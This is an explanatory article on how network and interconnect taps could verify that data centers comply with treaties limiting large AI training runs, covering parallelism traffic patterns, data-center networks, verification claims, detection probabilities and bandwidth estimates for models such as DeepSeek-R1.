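# Network and interconnect traffic taps for detecting large-scale AI training

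## How AI clusters communicate and what a network tap sees

A network tap is a device that copies or measures the traffic on a communication link without disrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep complete, time-stamped records of trading. Researchers in AI governance propose using them to check whether the operator of a large data center is training an AI model that an international agreement forbids. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. These chips constantly exchange intermediate results over cables, which an outside party can tap.

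*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. The other five are security features inside the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A large part of the appeal of taps is that inspectors could add some kinds to chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around taps until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

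### An example treaty

Suppose two rival states agree that their data centers may keep serving existing AI models to users, but that neither state will train a new model above a certain size. The treaty needs a number for that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one option, a compute threshold, which is a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could state it as a total of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). Detecting that some training is going on would not be enough, because some training would stay legal. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the examples of runs with small compute budgets and runs aimed at narrow, safe domains.

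The first state operates a data center with, say, 20,000 AI chips and declares that all of them answer users' questions. This state is the prover, the party that must show that it complies. The second state, or an inspectorate acting for both, is the verifier, which checks whether the prover complies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses the same two terms for a cluster's operator and its auditor.

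One facility can serve as a hybrid cluster for both training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers), according to Nokia's (2026) design guide for AI data centers, so the verifier has good reason to doubt a bare declaration. But the prover's model and its customers' text pass through the same cables, which gives it good reason to refuse an open inspection. If the two sides cannot find a check that both trust, *The Closing Window* mentions the last resort of switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would work, but it would also stop all the permitted inference.

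### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows the process from lines of Dante's *Divine Comedy* to the bits on a cable. Software first cuts the text into tokens, words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers the model can calculate with. Training then repeats one step many times.

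A training step is easiest to follow when every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the text. Each chip fetches its share from the storage systems, which creates the step's first network traffic. In the forward pass, the chip runs its tokens through the layers in order. Each layer turns its input vectors into new ones, called activations, and the last layer predicts the next token at every position. Since each chip has all the layers, the forward pass sends nothing to other chips.

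The backward pass comes next and also happens inside the chip. The software compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The result is the gradient, a set of numbers, about one per parameter, used to adjust the model.

Each copy of the model now has a gradient computed from different text, and if each chip applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart. The chips therefore perform an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from every chip and gives every chip the same total. This exchange produces the step's heavy traffic. Avesani and colleagues give its payload as the number of parameters times the bytes per number, regardless of how much text each chip has processed. They distinguish payload from traffic because the bytes that cross a particular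 cable also depend on the exchange algorithm and on where the chips sit.

Each chip then updates its own copy of the weights with the combined gradient, again without using the network, and the next step begins. The system also occasionally sends a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage so that training can resume after a failure.

In real systems these stages overlap, because machines usually start exchanging the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working on the earlier ones. The traffic is still rhythmic. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, show training traffic arriving in bursts that last less than a millisecond and fill a link to capacity. They add that a single slow machine can slow the whole cluster because the others have to wait for its contribution.

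### Splitting the work

A single chip cannot hold a full copy of a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. (GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the most common AI chips.) Training also needs memory for gradients and for the optimizer's state, the running averages and similar records that guide each update. Engineers therefore divide the model as well as the text. They divide the work in four main ways, each of which produces a different kind of traffic between chips.

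Data parallelism, described in the previous section, runs many copies of the model on different text and combines their gradients with an all-reduce in every step. Fully sharded data parallelism is a variant that saves memory by giving each chip only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. *ZipCCL* (2026) explains that the chips then collect the parameters they need through an all-gather, in which each chip contributes its slice and receives the slices of all the others. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the operation so that if N chips each contribute a block of the same size, each ends with N blocks. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each chip with its own slice of the sum. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce.

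Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. A layer mostly multiplies an input X by a matrix of weights A. If chip i holds a slice of each, it can compute a partial result Yᵢ = XᵢAᵢ, and the layer's output is the sum of all the partial results. An all-reduce inside the layer must deliver that sum to every chip before the next calculation can start, so engineers prefer to run tensor parallelism over the fastest links they have.

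Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips consecutive layers of the model. Each group sends its activations to the next group and, in training, later gets back the gradients for those activations. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes these as point-to-point transfers, from one sender to one receiver. The method's drawback is the "bubble", the time groups spend idle while waiting for work.

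In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips, so any chip may need to send tokens to any other, in an exchange called an all-to-all. According to *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026), this exchange happens twice per layer, once to deliver the tokens to their experts and once to gather the outputs.

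Large training runs combine several of these methods. Inference uses most of them too, which makes the job of the verifier in the example harder. A model too big for one chip in training is often too big for one chip when it serves users, so all-reduces, point-to-point transfers and all-to-alls also turn up in a legal chat service. But ordinary inference doesn't exchange gradients, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

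### One inference request

A request starts when a user's prompt, usually a small amount of text, arrives from outside the data center. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) describes the two phases in which the model then works. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits this phase. If the model is split across several chips, they exchange activations for the whole prompt at once, in comparatively large transfers. Prefill also produces the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model continue a text without reprocessing it.

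The second phase, decode, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs another pass through the whole model. Memory speed now limits how fast this runs, because the chip must keep reading the weights and cache but does little arithmetic with them. The traffic becomes a long series of small exchanges. With tensor parallelism, every token needs the all-reduces inside the layers. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) also reports one all-reduce per token at the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and a gather at the end, where one chip collects the scores from which the software picks the next token.

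Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, has spread each prefill unit over 4 servers and each decode unit over 18 (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). With this split, the KV cache has to travel from the prefill machines to the decode machines, and this transfer can be large even though it contains no gradients.

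Like the user's prompt, the model's answer crosses the building's outside connection as text. Chat services often send each token separately, in a wrapper of formatting that Cankaya and colleagues put at about 200 bytes, many times the size of the token itself. This traffic is still small compared with the traffic inside the building. They estimate that a group of 256 GPUs serving users at full capacity sends less than one gigabit per second.

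Inference can generate heavy traffic inside the data center. Google builds one version of its AI chip, the TPU 8i, mainly for serving models and related work, and it redesigned the links between these chips because all-to-all traffic was slowing them down. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, report that the longest route among 1,024 chips fell from 16 hops to 7.

### The four networks

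The exchanges described so far run over more than one set of cables. An AI data center has four networks, at least by function, and their speeds differ greatly.

The scale-up network joins chips within a server or a rack and is the fastest. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, which connects the 72 GPUs in a rack of the company's current Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA's product page lists speeds of 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each GPU and 216 TB/s for the rack, but a preliminary NVIDIA data sheet from June 2026 lists 3.6 TB/s and 260 TB/s. Google's scale-up networks extend much further than a rack. Gupta and Mugazambi report that a single one connects 9,600 of Google's TPU 8t training chips.

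The scale-out network joins servers and racks into a cluster. It uses either Ethernet, the common standard for office and internet networks, or InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* page lists 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second for a rack's 72 GPUs, or two per GPU. That gives each GPU 0.4 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is roughly an eighth of the NVLink speed. The network's total capacity can still be vast. Siman-Tov and Singh describe a Google scale-out network that links 134,000 chips and can carry 47 petabits per second between its two halves.

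The storage network connects the computing servers to the systems that hold datasets and checkpoints. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for clusters of Rubin servers, this network supplies 400 gigabytes per second to a unit of 576 GPUs. That is about 0.7 gigabytes per second for each GPU, less than a hundredth of the scale-out network's capacity.

The front-end network carries nearly everything else: user requests and answers, the commands that start and stop jobs, software downloads, and administrators' logins. A Vera Rubin rack has 18 front-end network cards, each with two ports of 400 gigabits per second, and storage traffic can use them too. NVIDIA's product page gives 0.45 terabytes per second of networking per GPU, which matches all the ports on the rack, while the data sheet gives 0.4, which matches the scale-out ports alone. The front-end cards seem to account for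 the difference.

| Network | What it joins | Typical traffic | Speed in NVIDIA's Rubin generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Chips in a server or rack | Tensor- and expert-parallel exchanges | 3 to 3.6 TB/s per GPU, both directions |
| Scale-out | Servers and racks in a cluster | Gradients, pipeline transfers, KV caches | 0.4 TB/s per GPU, both directions |
| Storage | Servers and storage systems | Datasets, checkpoints | 400 GB/s per 576 GPUs |
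| Front-end | Servers, the rest of the data center, the outside | Prompts, answers, job control | 0.05 TB/s per GPU, both directions, shared with storage |

*AI Server Clusters* (Black, 2026) gives typical delays of under 1 microsecond for the scale-up network, under 5 for the scale-out network and under 20 for the front end. The scale-up network also works differently from the other two, in that its chips read and write one another's memory directly and its packets have no internet-style addresses. Software built to analyze ordinary network traffic would therefore reveal little about this traffic.

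Engineers sort this traffic by direction. North-south traffic passes between a data center, or a group of chips within it, and the outside. East-west traffic passes between machines inside. Companies use these terms differently, and the confusion is usually over storage traffic. Cankaya counts it as east-west because it stays in the building, while NVIDIA and Google put it on the network they call north-south. If the terms are defined by where traffic goes, storage traffic that stays inside the facility is east-west, even on a network labeled north-south.

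A verifier cannot assume that the four networks have separate cables. In NVIDIA's reference design, storage and job-control traffic share the same physical Ethernet, and only software separates them. According to Black, storage starts out on the front-end network but moves to the scale-out network for the most demanding work, such as checkpoints and KV caches. Siman-Tov and Singh report that Google also uses its front-end network to connect several sites for very large training runs, so training traffic can leave a building over links that would otherwise carry user requests and files. The small management network, which staff use to restart machines and read their sensors, is slow, but in NVIDIA's reference design it has its own connection to the outside.

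### What a tap records

A tap can be passive or active. A passive tap only copies the traffic. On an optical fiber, for instance, it can divert part of the light to a recorder while the rest continues along the link. An active tap receives the traffic and forwards it, so it can also change the timing or clean up parts of the message. The best choice for a link depends on its speed and whether it uses optical fiber or copper.

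Any form of tap can record three layers of information. The shallowest is a count of the bytes that cross the link in each direction every second or millisecond. In the example, the verifier could use a counter on the scale-out links to check whether 20,000 chips exchange data in the synchronized bursts of a training run, without learning what any user asked.

Data on an Ethernet or InfiniBand network travels in packets, each with a header that contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and some protocol details. These endpoints, together with volume, timing and direction, make up the traffic metadata. A verifier can use the headers to map which machines exchange data, but the map can be misleading because an address may belong to a relay. Nokia gives the example of GPU 0 in one server sending data to GPU 3 in another. The data first moves over the internal link to GPU 3 in its own server,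 then goes out on the network. A tap outside the server would record a transfer from one GPU 3 to the other.

The deepest layer is the content, which consists of prompts and answers on the front-end network, datasets and weights on the storage network, and activations and gradients on the links between chips. Cankaya considers activations, gradients and similar data highly effective for identifying individual computations, since a different model or text would produce different numbers. But the prover needs to keep this data secret. Cankaya therefore proposes that the tap pass on the headers and a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that lets the verifier detect any later change to the data. The prover would keep the original in case the verifier challenges it. Encryption complicates monitoring most at this layer and leaves traffic volume and timing largely visible.

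Network taps do not record the computation inside GPUs. *A Study of Skews, Imbalances, and Pathological Conditions in LLM Inference Deployment* (Khan and Moye, 2025) examined what a programmable network card installed in a server could observe. The card is well placed to time every packet between servers and to monitor data moving between the server's main processor and its GPUs, but it cannot observe matrix multiplications inside a GPU or exchanges over NVLink. A tap on a scale-out cable misses both as well. In the example data center, it would record gradients sent between racks but miss data that the 72 GPUs in one rack send only to each other.

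## Deciding what the taps must show

Before choosing cables or devices, the two states in the example have to agree on what the taps should show. "The data center complies" is too vague to test. A treaty might forbid large training runs, limit the total amount of training, require the prover to declare every workload, or permit only certain models, and each rule needs different evidence. The choice of evidence also determines how much the verifier learns about the prover's business, since byte counts reveal far less than prompts or weights.

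### Four claims

The easiest claim to support is that no large training run is under way. Traffic metadata could be enough, since the synchronized bursts of gradient exchange show up in a simple byte count. Months without such bursts would be good evidence against an ordinary run, but weaker evidence against one designed to communicate rarely.

Showing that total training stays below a limit is harder, because the limit is on arithmetic and the taps record only traffic. The verifier can still use metadata to calculate an upper bound, by multiplying the number of chips that seem to be training by the hours they spend on it and by their top speed. This bound may be very loose, since Baker and colleagues report that chips can run anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. If the limit applies to each model, the verifier must also identify which runs trained the same model.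 A run that stops in March and resumes from a checkpoint in June appears in the metadata as two runs. To add them together, the verifier must know that the second started from the weights the first produced, which requires the content of the traffic or at least a hash of the checkpoint.

A treaty might instead require that only declared workloads run. Metadata can expose some false declarations, such as a "chat service" whose racks all exchange hundreds of gigabytes in step, but it cannot confirm that a declaration is true. The size of an all-reduce payload does not depend on the training data, so two models of the same design, one trained on poetry and the other on virus genomes, would produce much the same traffic metadata. To confirm a declaration, the verifier needs the content of the traffic, or hashes of it together with recomputation of a random sample.

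The hardest claim to verify is that only approved models ran. A prover could train an approved model briefly on forbidden data and serve the result. The new model would have the same size and structure as the old one, so its inference traffic would have the same volume and timing. The verifier therefore needs evidence that ties each answer to a particular set of weights. Cankaya aims for this in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes evidence that can identify every forward pass uniquely. The verifier can then check the weights mechanically against an approved list, but someone still has to test the models and decide which ones belong on it.

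### How the proposal developed

Before network taps were proposed for monitoring AI training, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using the AI chips themselves. Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The prover would store a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would check that retraining from the transcript reproduced the snapshots from a random sample of chips. The plan depended on security features that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold did not have.

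Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, looked for ways to check that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. One is compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. They also saw promise in bandwidth caps around groups of chips, which require physical access to the building but no access to anyone's code.

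In July 2025 Baker and colleagues made network taps a verification layer of their own. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from 2025, asked whether verification could work under four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many small data centers at little cost.
- Better algorithms quickly raise what a given amount of computing can achieve.
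- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties have to cover that secret work too.

They concluded that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine simple, purpose-built devices in each data center with a separate facility, vetted by both sides, that analyzes the secret data. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed in 2026 belongs to this line of work. It would capture evidence on the links between a data center and the outside world, and others would judge whether the declared work is legal.

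### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two goals, each with two parts. Suppose the prover declares that its 20,000 chips spent September serving a particular model. Subgoal 1.A is to check that the declaration is accurate, meaning that this model produced the recorded answers. Subgoal 1.B is to check that the declared work obeys the rules, for example that the model passed a required safety test. Subgoal 2.A is to check that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Subgoal 2.B is to check that the prover has no undeclared clusters elsewhere.

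Network taps can help with accuracy (1.A) and with undeclared work on declared chips (2.A). Even for these subgoals, Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. For a single declared data center, the four claims match the subgoals roughly as follows.

| Claim | Are metadata enough? | Is content needed? | Subgoals involved |
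|---|---|---|---|
| No large training run is under way | Possibly | No, if the traffic is clear | Part of 2.A |
| Total training stays below a limit | For an upper bound | To link separate runs of one model | 2.A, and 1.A for declared training |
| Only declared workloads ran | Only to expose some false declarations | Yes, or hashes with recomputation | 1.A and 2.A |
| Only approved models ran | No | Yes, plus tests of the models | 1.A, 1.B and 2.A |

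The verifier can skip some of this work if the treaty forbids only certain kinds of training. Baker and colleagues suggest first measuring how much computing goes to AI development and how much to other purposes, then doing the detailed checks only on development.

Taps cannot find undeclared data centers, because a tap records only the link it is attached to. Finding them is a separate task (subgoal 2.B), which Cankaya and colleagues exclude from their design. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier follow random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Hidden data centers may be hard to spot, and distributed training could let many small sites act as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Shavit points out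 that, because of chips sold before tracking began, training runs below a certain size still could not be reliably detected.

The gap matters because a prover who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose the taps would catch 99% of violations in declared data centers, but inspectors would find a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The prover would build the hidden cluster, and the whole system's detection rate would be about 30%, even with better taps.

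### A prover who cheats only when it seems safe

Shavit describes this kind of prover as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover accepts the taps and admits the inspectors, because refusing would look like guilt. Scher and Thiergart assume it also has the money and expertise of a state.

A verifier can deter a covert adversary without catching every violation. If G is the gain from cheating unnoticed, L the loss from being caught, and d the probability of detection, cheating has a positive expected value when (1 − d)G is greater than dL. The verifier therefore needs d to exceed G/(G + L). That threshold is 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A government that regards advanced AI as decisive for its security may well put the gain that high.

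This calculation assumes that a prover who is caught loses the gain, which may not be true if the verifier is slow. Shavit warns that once a forbidden run has finished, people can copy the weights undetectably. The verifier's deadline depends on the treaty's limit. If, for simplicity, we assume that each of the 20,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the cluster performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster would reach that figure in about six days and 10²⁶ in about 58. Monthly checks could catch a run before it passed 10²⁶, but might come too late for 10²⁵.

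The prover could also divert only some of the chips. If compute accounting left 5% of the chip-hours unexplained, that would be equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time, which would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The verifier would have more time to detect the training, but each day's evidence would be weaker.

Research on power meters gives some idea of what a coarse signal can detect over time. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a facility's power use for the rhythm of training steps. Its "anytime-valid" test keeps the false-alarm rate under control however often the verifier checks the result. Over a long run, the test caught most deliberately hidden training within a day. In the hardest case, about one run in seven still escaped after a day, but hiding it took 93% more computing to reach the same model quality. On the same chips,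 such a run would last almost twice as long, giving the verifier more days to notice it. These results don't establish whether network taps would do as well against a determined prover, but they show why a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a monitor.

False alarms limit how sensitive the verifier can make its tests. At 72 chips per rack, the example data center has about 278 racks. If the verifier tested each one daily and 1% of the tests gave a false alarm, it would wrongly suspect an honest prover about 1,000 times a year. To bring that down to one a year, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Cankaya's overview warns that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, but that a cheater can pass off violations as faults if the verifier usually accepts that excuse.

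Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious facility more closely. It could go on to demand more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. They also mention partial penalties to discourage a prover from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

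The probability of detection is easier to calculate when the verifier checks individual records. If a fraction p of the prover's records is false, and a check always recognizes a false record, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability, no matter how much traffic the data center handles. If only one record in a million were false, the same number of checks would detect it about 0.3% of the time. Random sampling therefore suits a ban on large training runs, which should affect many records, much better than a ban that a single answer could violate.

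### Coarse or detailed verification

Researchers disagree about whether the easier claims are worth verifying. Cankaya's overview argues that a treaty between rivals needs more than coarse totals, such as the number of operations that went into a model or the share of computing used for training rather than inference. Such totals reveal little about what a model learned from or what people use it for. Cankaya wants evidence about individual computations, which the verifier could re-examine later with better software or under new rules. Baker and colleagues partly agree. They consider workload classification, which uses high-level measurements to tell training from inference, too coarse to complete any of their four subgoals on its own.

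The main argument for coarse checks is that they could be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* rates several methods by whether governments could securely introduce them with one year's notice. Its rating is yes for bandwidth limits but only "probably" for recomputing outputs. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* presents the company's own bandwidth design as a first phase, with full taps and recomputation to follow. The design would aim to show that frontier training is either absent or too slow and costly to be worthwhile. According to Ansari, operators who cooperate can already use workload classification, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

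Coarse checks also expose less information. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover must keep the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires, and that archive needs protection too. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) suggest that it could be useful to show only that a company's chips do some kinds of work and not others.

Cankaya's objection is strongest for treaties that permit some training runs and forbid others of similar size, because counting bytes could not distinguish them. For a plain ban on large new runs, coarse evidence is relevant, and its value depends on how well it withstands evasion. It could also give the verifier an early indication of where to look more closely. Even the detailed approach would probably start with partial coverage. Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps on a data center's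 outside links would be less than 0.01% of the facility's price, but expects taps on the internal links to need a gradual rollout and random sampling. Until the internal taps are in place, coarse measurements may be the only network evidence the verifier has from inside the building.

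## Calculating the traffic that training and inference produce

Before reading a byte counter, the verifier needs to know roughly how much traffic to expect. It can estimate this from the model's size and numerical precision, the length of a training step, and the speed at which chips serve tokens. The prover may keep some of these values secret, but published models give a good idea of their range.

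### Ring all-reduce

Suppose N copies of a model have each computed a gradient of S bytes, and every copy needs the sum. In the simplest method, each copy sends its whole gradient to every other copy, so each sends (N − 1)S bytes. Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic for ring all-reduce, which sends much less data and which engineers generally prefer for large payloads.

The copies form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into N chunks of S/N bytes. In the first round, copy 1 sends its chunk 1 to copy 2, copy 2 sends its chunk 2 to copy 3, and so on around the ring. Each receiver adds the incoming numbers to its own version of that chunk and sends the sum on in the next round. With four copies, chunk 1 starts at copy 1, and copies 2, 3 and 4 add their versions in turn, so copy 4 has the complete sum after three rounds. The other chunks go around the ring in the same way, each starting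 at a different copy. After N − 1 rounds, each copy has one fully summed chunk, which completes the reduce-scatter. In the all-gather, the copies pass the summed chunks around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every copy has all of them.

Each copy has now sent one chunk in each of 2(N − 1) rounds, a total of

V = 2(N − 1) × S/N = 2S(N − 1)/N.

It has also received the same amount. V equals S for two copies, 1.5S for four and 1.98S for 100, and it never reaches 2S. The verifier can therefore make a good prediction without knowing how many copies there are. The main alternative for smaller payloads passes data up and down a tree of chips, which spreads the load unevenly but has the same average per copy.

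Dividing V by the step time gives the average bandwidth that each copy needs for its gradients.

### The DeepSeek-R1 estimate

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, its gradients take up 1.342 terabytes. If a step lasts 10 seconds, a copy of the model that sends its gradients once per step needs an average of 134 gigabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give about twice that, 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, because they also count what the copy receives. They then round down to 10¹¹.

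The calculation assumes that each copy of the model sends its gradients once and receives the combined gradients once, as it would if a central server added them. In a ring with many copies, each copy would send almost twice as much, or 268 gigabytes per second, which is the same order of magnitude.

The inference estimate is for a group of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. That comes to 1.44 megabytes per second, which matches the reported figure of 1.4. By this estimate, gradients need about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as the text that goes in and out of a served model.

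The 10-second step is plausible. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training time of 3.7 days per trillion tokens for V3, which has the same architecture as R1. That is about 3.1 million tokens per second, or 31 million per 10-second step. Doubling the tokens per step on the same chips would double the step time and halve the average gradient traffic.

The inference speed varies more. In DeepSeek's own service, a server with eight H800 GPUs averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode, which is about 9,200 or 1,850 per GPU. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input and 13,386 output tokens per second on each of NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPUs. At the highest of these speeds, the text for 72 GPUs would total 3.8 megabytes per second. The formatting around the text affects traffic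 more than the speed does. If the 200-byte wrapper that chat services put around each output token also crossed the boundary, 10,000 tokens per second per GPU would produce 144 megabytes per second, and gradient traffic would be only about 930 times as large.

An older estimate gives a larger gap. Scher and Thiergart calculated in 2024 that copies of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, would each send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second during training, with a step time of 6.2 seconds. A group of 128 GPUs serving the model would receive about 85 kilobytes of text per second, 1.5 million times less. Their gap is larger mostly because they assumed slower inference, at about 310 tokens per second per GPU. Inference has become faster since then, partly because chips and software have improved and partly because of model design, as DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its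 parameters for each token. The gap will narrow further if chips serve tokens faster while training steps stay about as long.

Scher and Thiergart also calculated that a group needs only 45 kilobytes of text per second during training. Gradients therefore account for the entire gap between training and inference traffic. If the verifier could observe only the text entering the group, training would appear to use even less traffic than inference.

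### Sharding and precision

The table shows how the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 changes with the exchange method and the number of bytes per gradient value, again with a 10-second step.

| Exchange | Bytes per value | Each copy sends per step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send once, receive once | 2 | 1.34 TB | 134 GB/s |
| Ring, many copies | 1 | 1.34 TB | 134 GB/s |
| Ring, many copies | 2 | 2.68 TB | 268 GB/s |
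| Ring, many copies | 4 | 5.37 TB | 537 GB/s |
| Ring, two copies | 4 | 2.68 TB | 268 GB/s |

The last row comes closest to how DeepSeek trained V3. The company used 2,048 GPUs, with 16 pipeline stages and each stage's experts spread over 64 GPUs. A complete set of experts therefore took up 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster held two sets. *Memory*, ezyang's analysis of how V3 fits on its chips, points out that the experts contain more than 40 times as many parameters as the rest of the model's layers, so N was 2 for nearly all the gradients. DeepSeek also stored the gradients at 32 bits for stability. If it sent them at 32 bits too, each half of the cluster sent 2.68 terabytes per step.

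Splitting a copy of the model over more chips divides its traffic among more links without reducing the total. If 72 chips hold one copy, each has 18.6 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients to combine with the same slice from the other copies. In a large ring, each chip sends about 37 gigabytes per step, an average of 3.7 gigabytes per second. A Rubin-generation GPU can send 200 gigabytes per second over the scale-out network, so the exchange could take less than 0.2 seconds of the 10-second step. A verifier that reads a link's traffic counter once a minute would see the link about 2% busy, while one that reads it every few milliseconds would see bursts at full speed. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass would spread these bursts out.

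Fully sharded data parallelism can increase the total traffic. An all-gather of the parameters and a reduce-scatter of the gradients together move as much data as an all-reduce at the same precision. But to save memory, many systems discard the gathered parameters after the forward pass and gather them again for the backward pass, which raises the volume to 3S(N − 1)/N. Systems that split the batch into several portions may repeat the gathering for each one. According to ezyang, full sharding would have left DeepSeek's cluster either out of memory or waiting for the network.

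The formula can also overestimate the traffic. S covers only the parameters that training changes, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention LoRA, a method that trains a small fraction of the weights and so needs less communication. Methods that synchronize only once every few hundred steps also reduce average traffic.

### Heavy traffic inside a served model

All these estimates compare gradient traffic with text traffic. The chips running a single copy of a model also exchange activations, and during inference this exchange can produce more traffic than gradient exchange does during training.

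Even in training, activations produce more traffic than gradients. Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic for a small 12-layer model whose 16-bit gradients take up 256 megabytes. If tensor parallelism splits its layers across chips, each batch requires four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each with a payload of about 50 megabytes. A training step has two batches, so these all-reduces total 4.8 gigabytes, or 19 times the size of the gradients. *UB-Mesh* (2025) gives a similar proportion for a model with two trillion parameters, where tensor parallelism and a related method that splits long texts across chips accounted for about 97% of training traffic. Inference has no backward pass, but it still requires the two forward all-reduces in every layer.

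Expert parallelism can be just as demanding. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the traffic. In each layer, a token's activation vector of about 7,000 numbers goes to nine experts at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number, for a total of 7,000 × 9 × (1 + 2) = 189,000 bytes. Over the model's 61 layers, each token generates about 11.5 megabytes of traffic, nearly six million times the two bytes that represent the token itself.

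At the 1,850 output tokens per second that each GPU in DeepSeek's service produces, this comes to about 21 gigabytes per second per GPU. Each of the service's decode units has 144 GPUs, which would send each other about 3 terabytes per second in total, roughly 23 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's one-way figure for the gradients of a whole copy of the model. The true number is somewhat lower, because some of a token's experts are on its own GPU. Other operators reach similar speeds, and vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, cites 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a cluster of H200 GPUs connected by InfiniBand.

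Newer hardware carries more of this traffic. LMSYS cut the outgoing vectors to half a byte per number. If the results still come back at two bytes, its 13,386 output tokens per second would produce about 129 gigabytes per second per GPU. LMSYS spread decoding over only 48 GPUs, few enough to fit in one 72-GPU rack, so all of this traffic could stay on NVLink, where a tap on the scale-out network would miss it.

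An operator can't send this exchange over a slow link to satisfy a verifier without slowing users' answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 400-gigabit InfiniBand would limit each user's answer to 67 tokens per second, even in ideal conditions. With the bandwidth of a GB200 rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

### Moving the KV cache

The KV cache adds traffic when prefill and decode run on separate servers. Its size depends on the model's design. Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 32,000-token prompt takes up about 64 kilobytes as text, but its cache comes to 2.2 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3 and 16.5 gigabytes with Llama.

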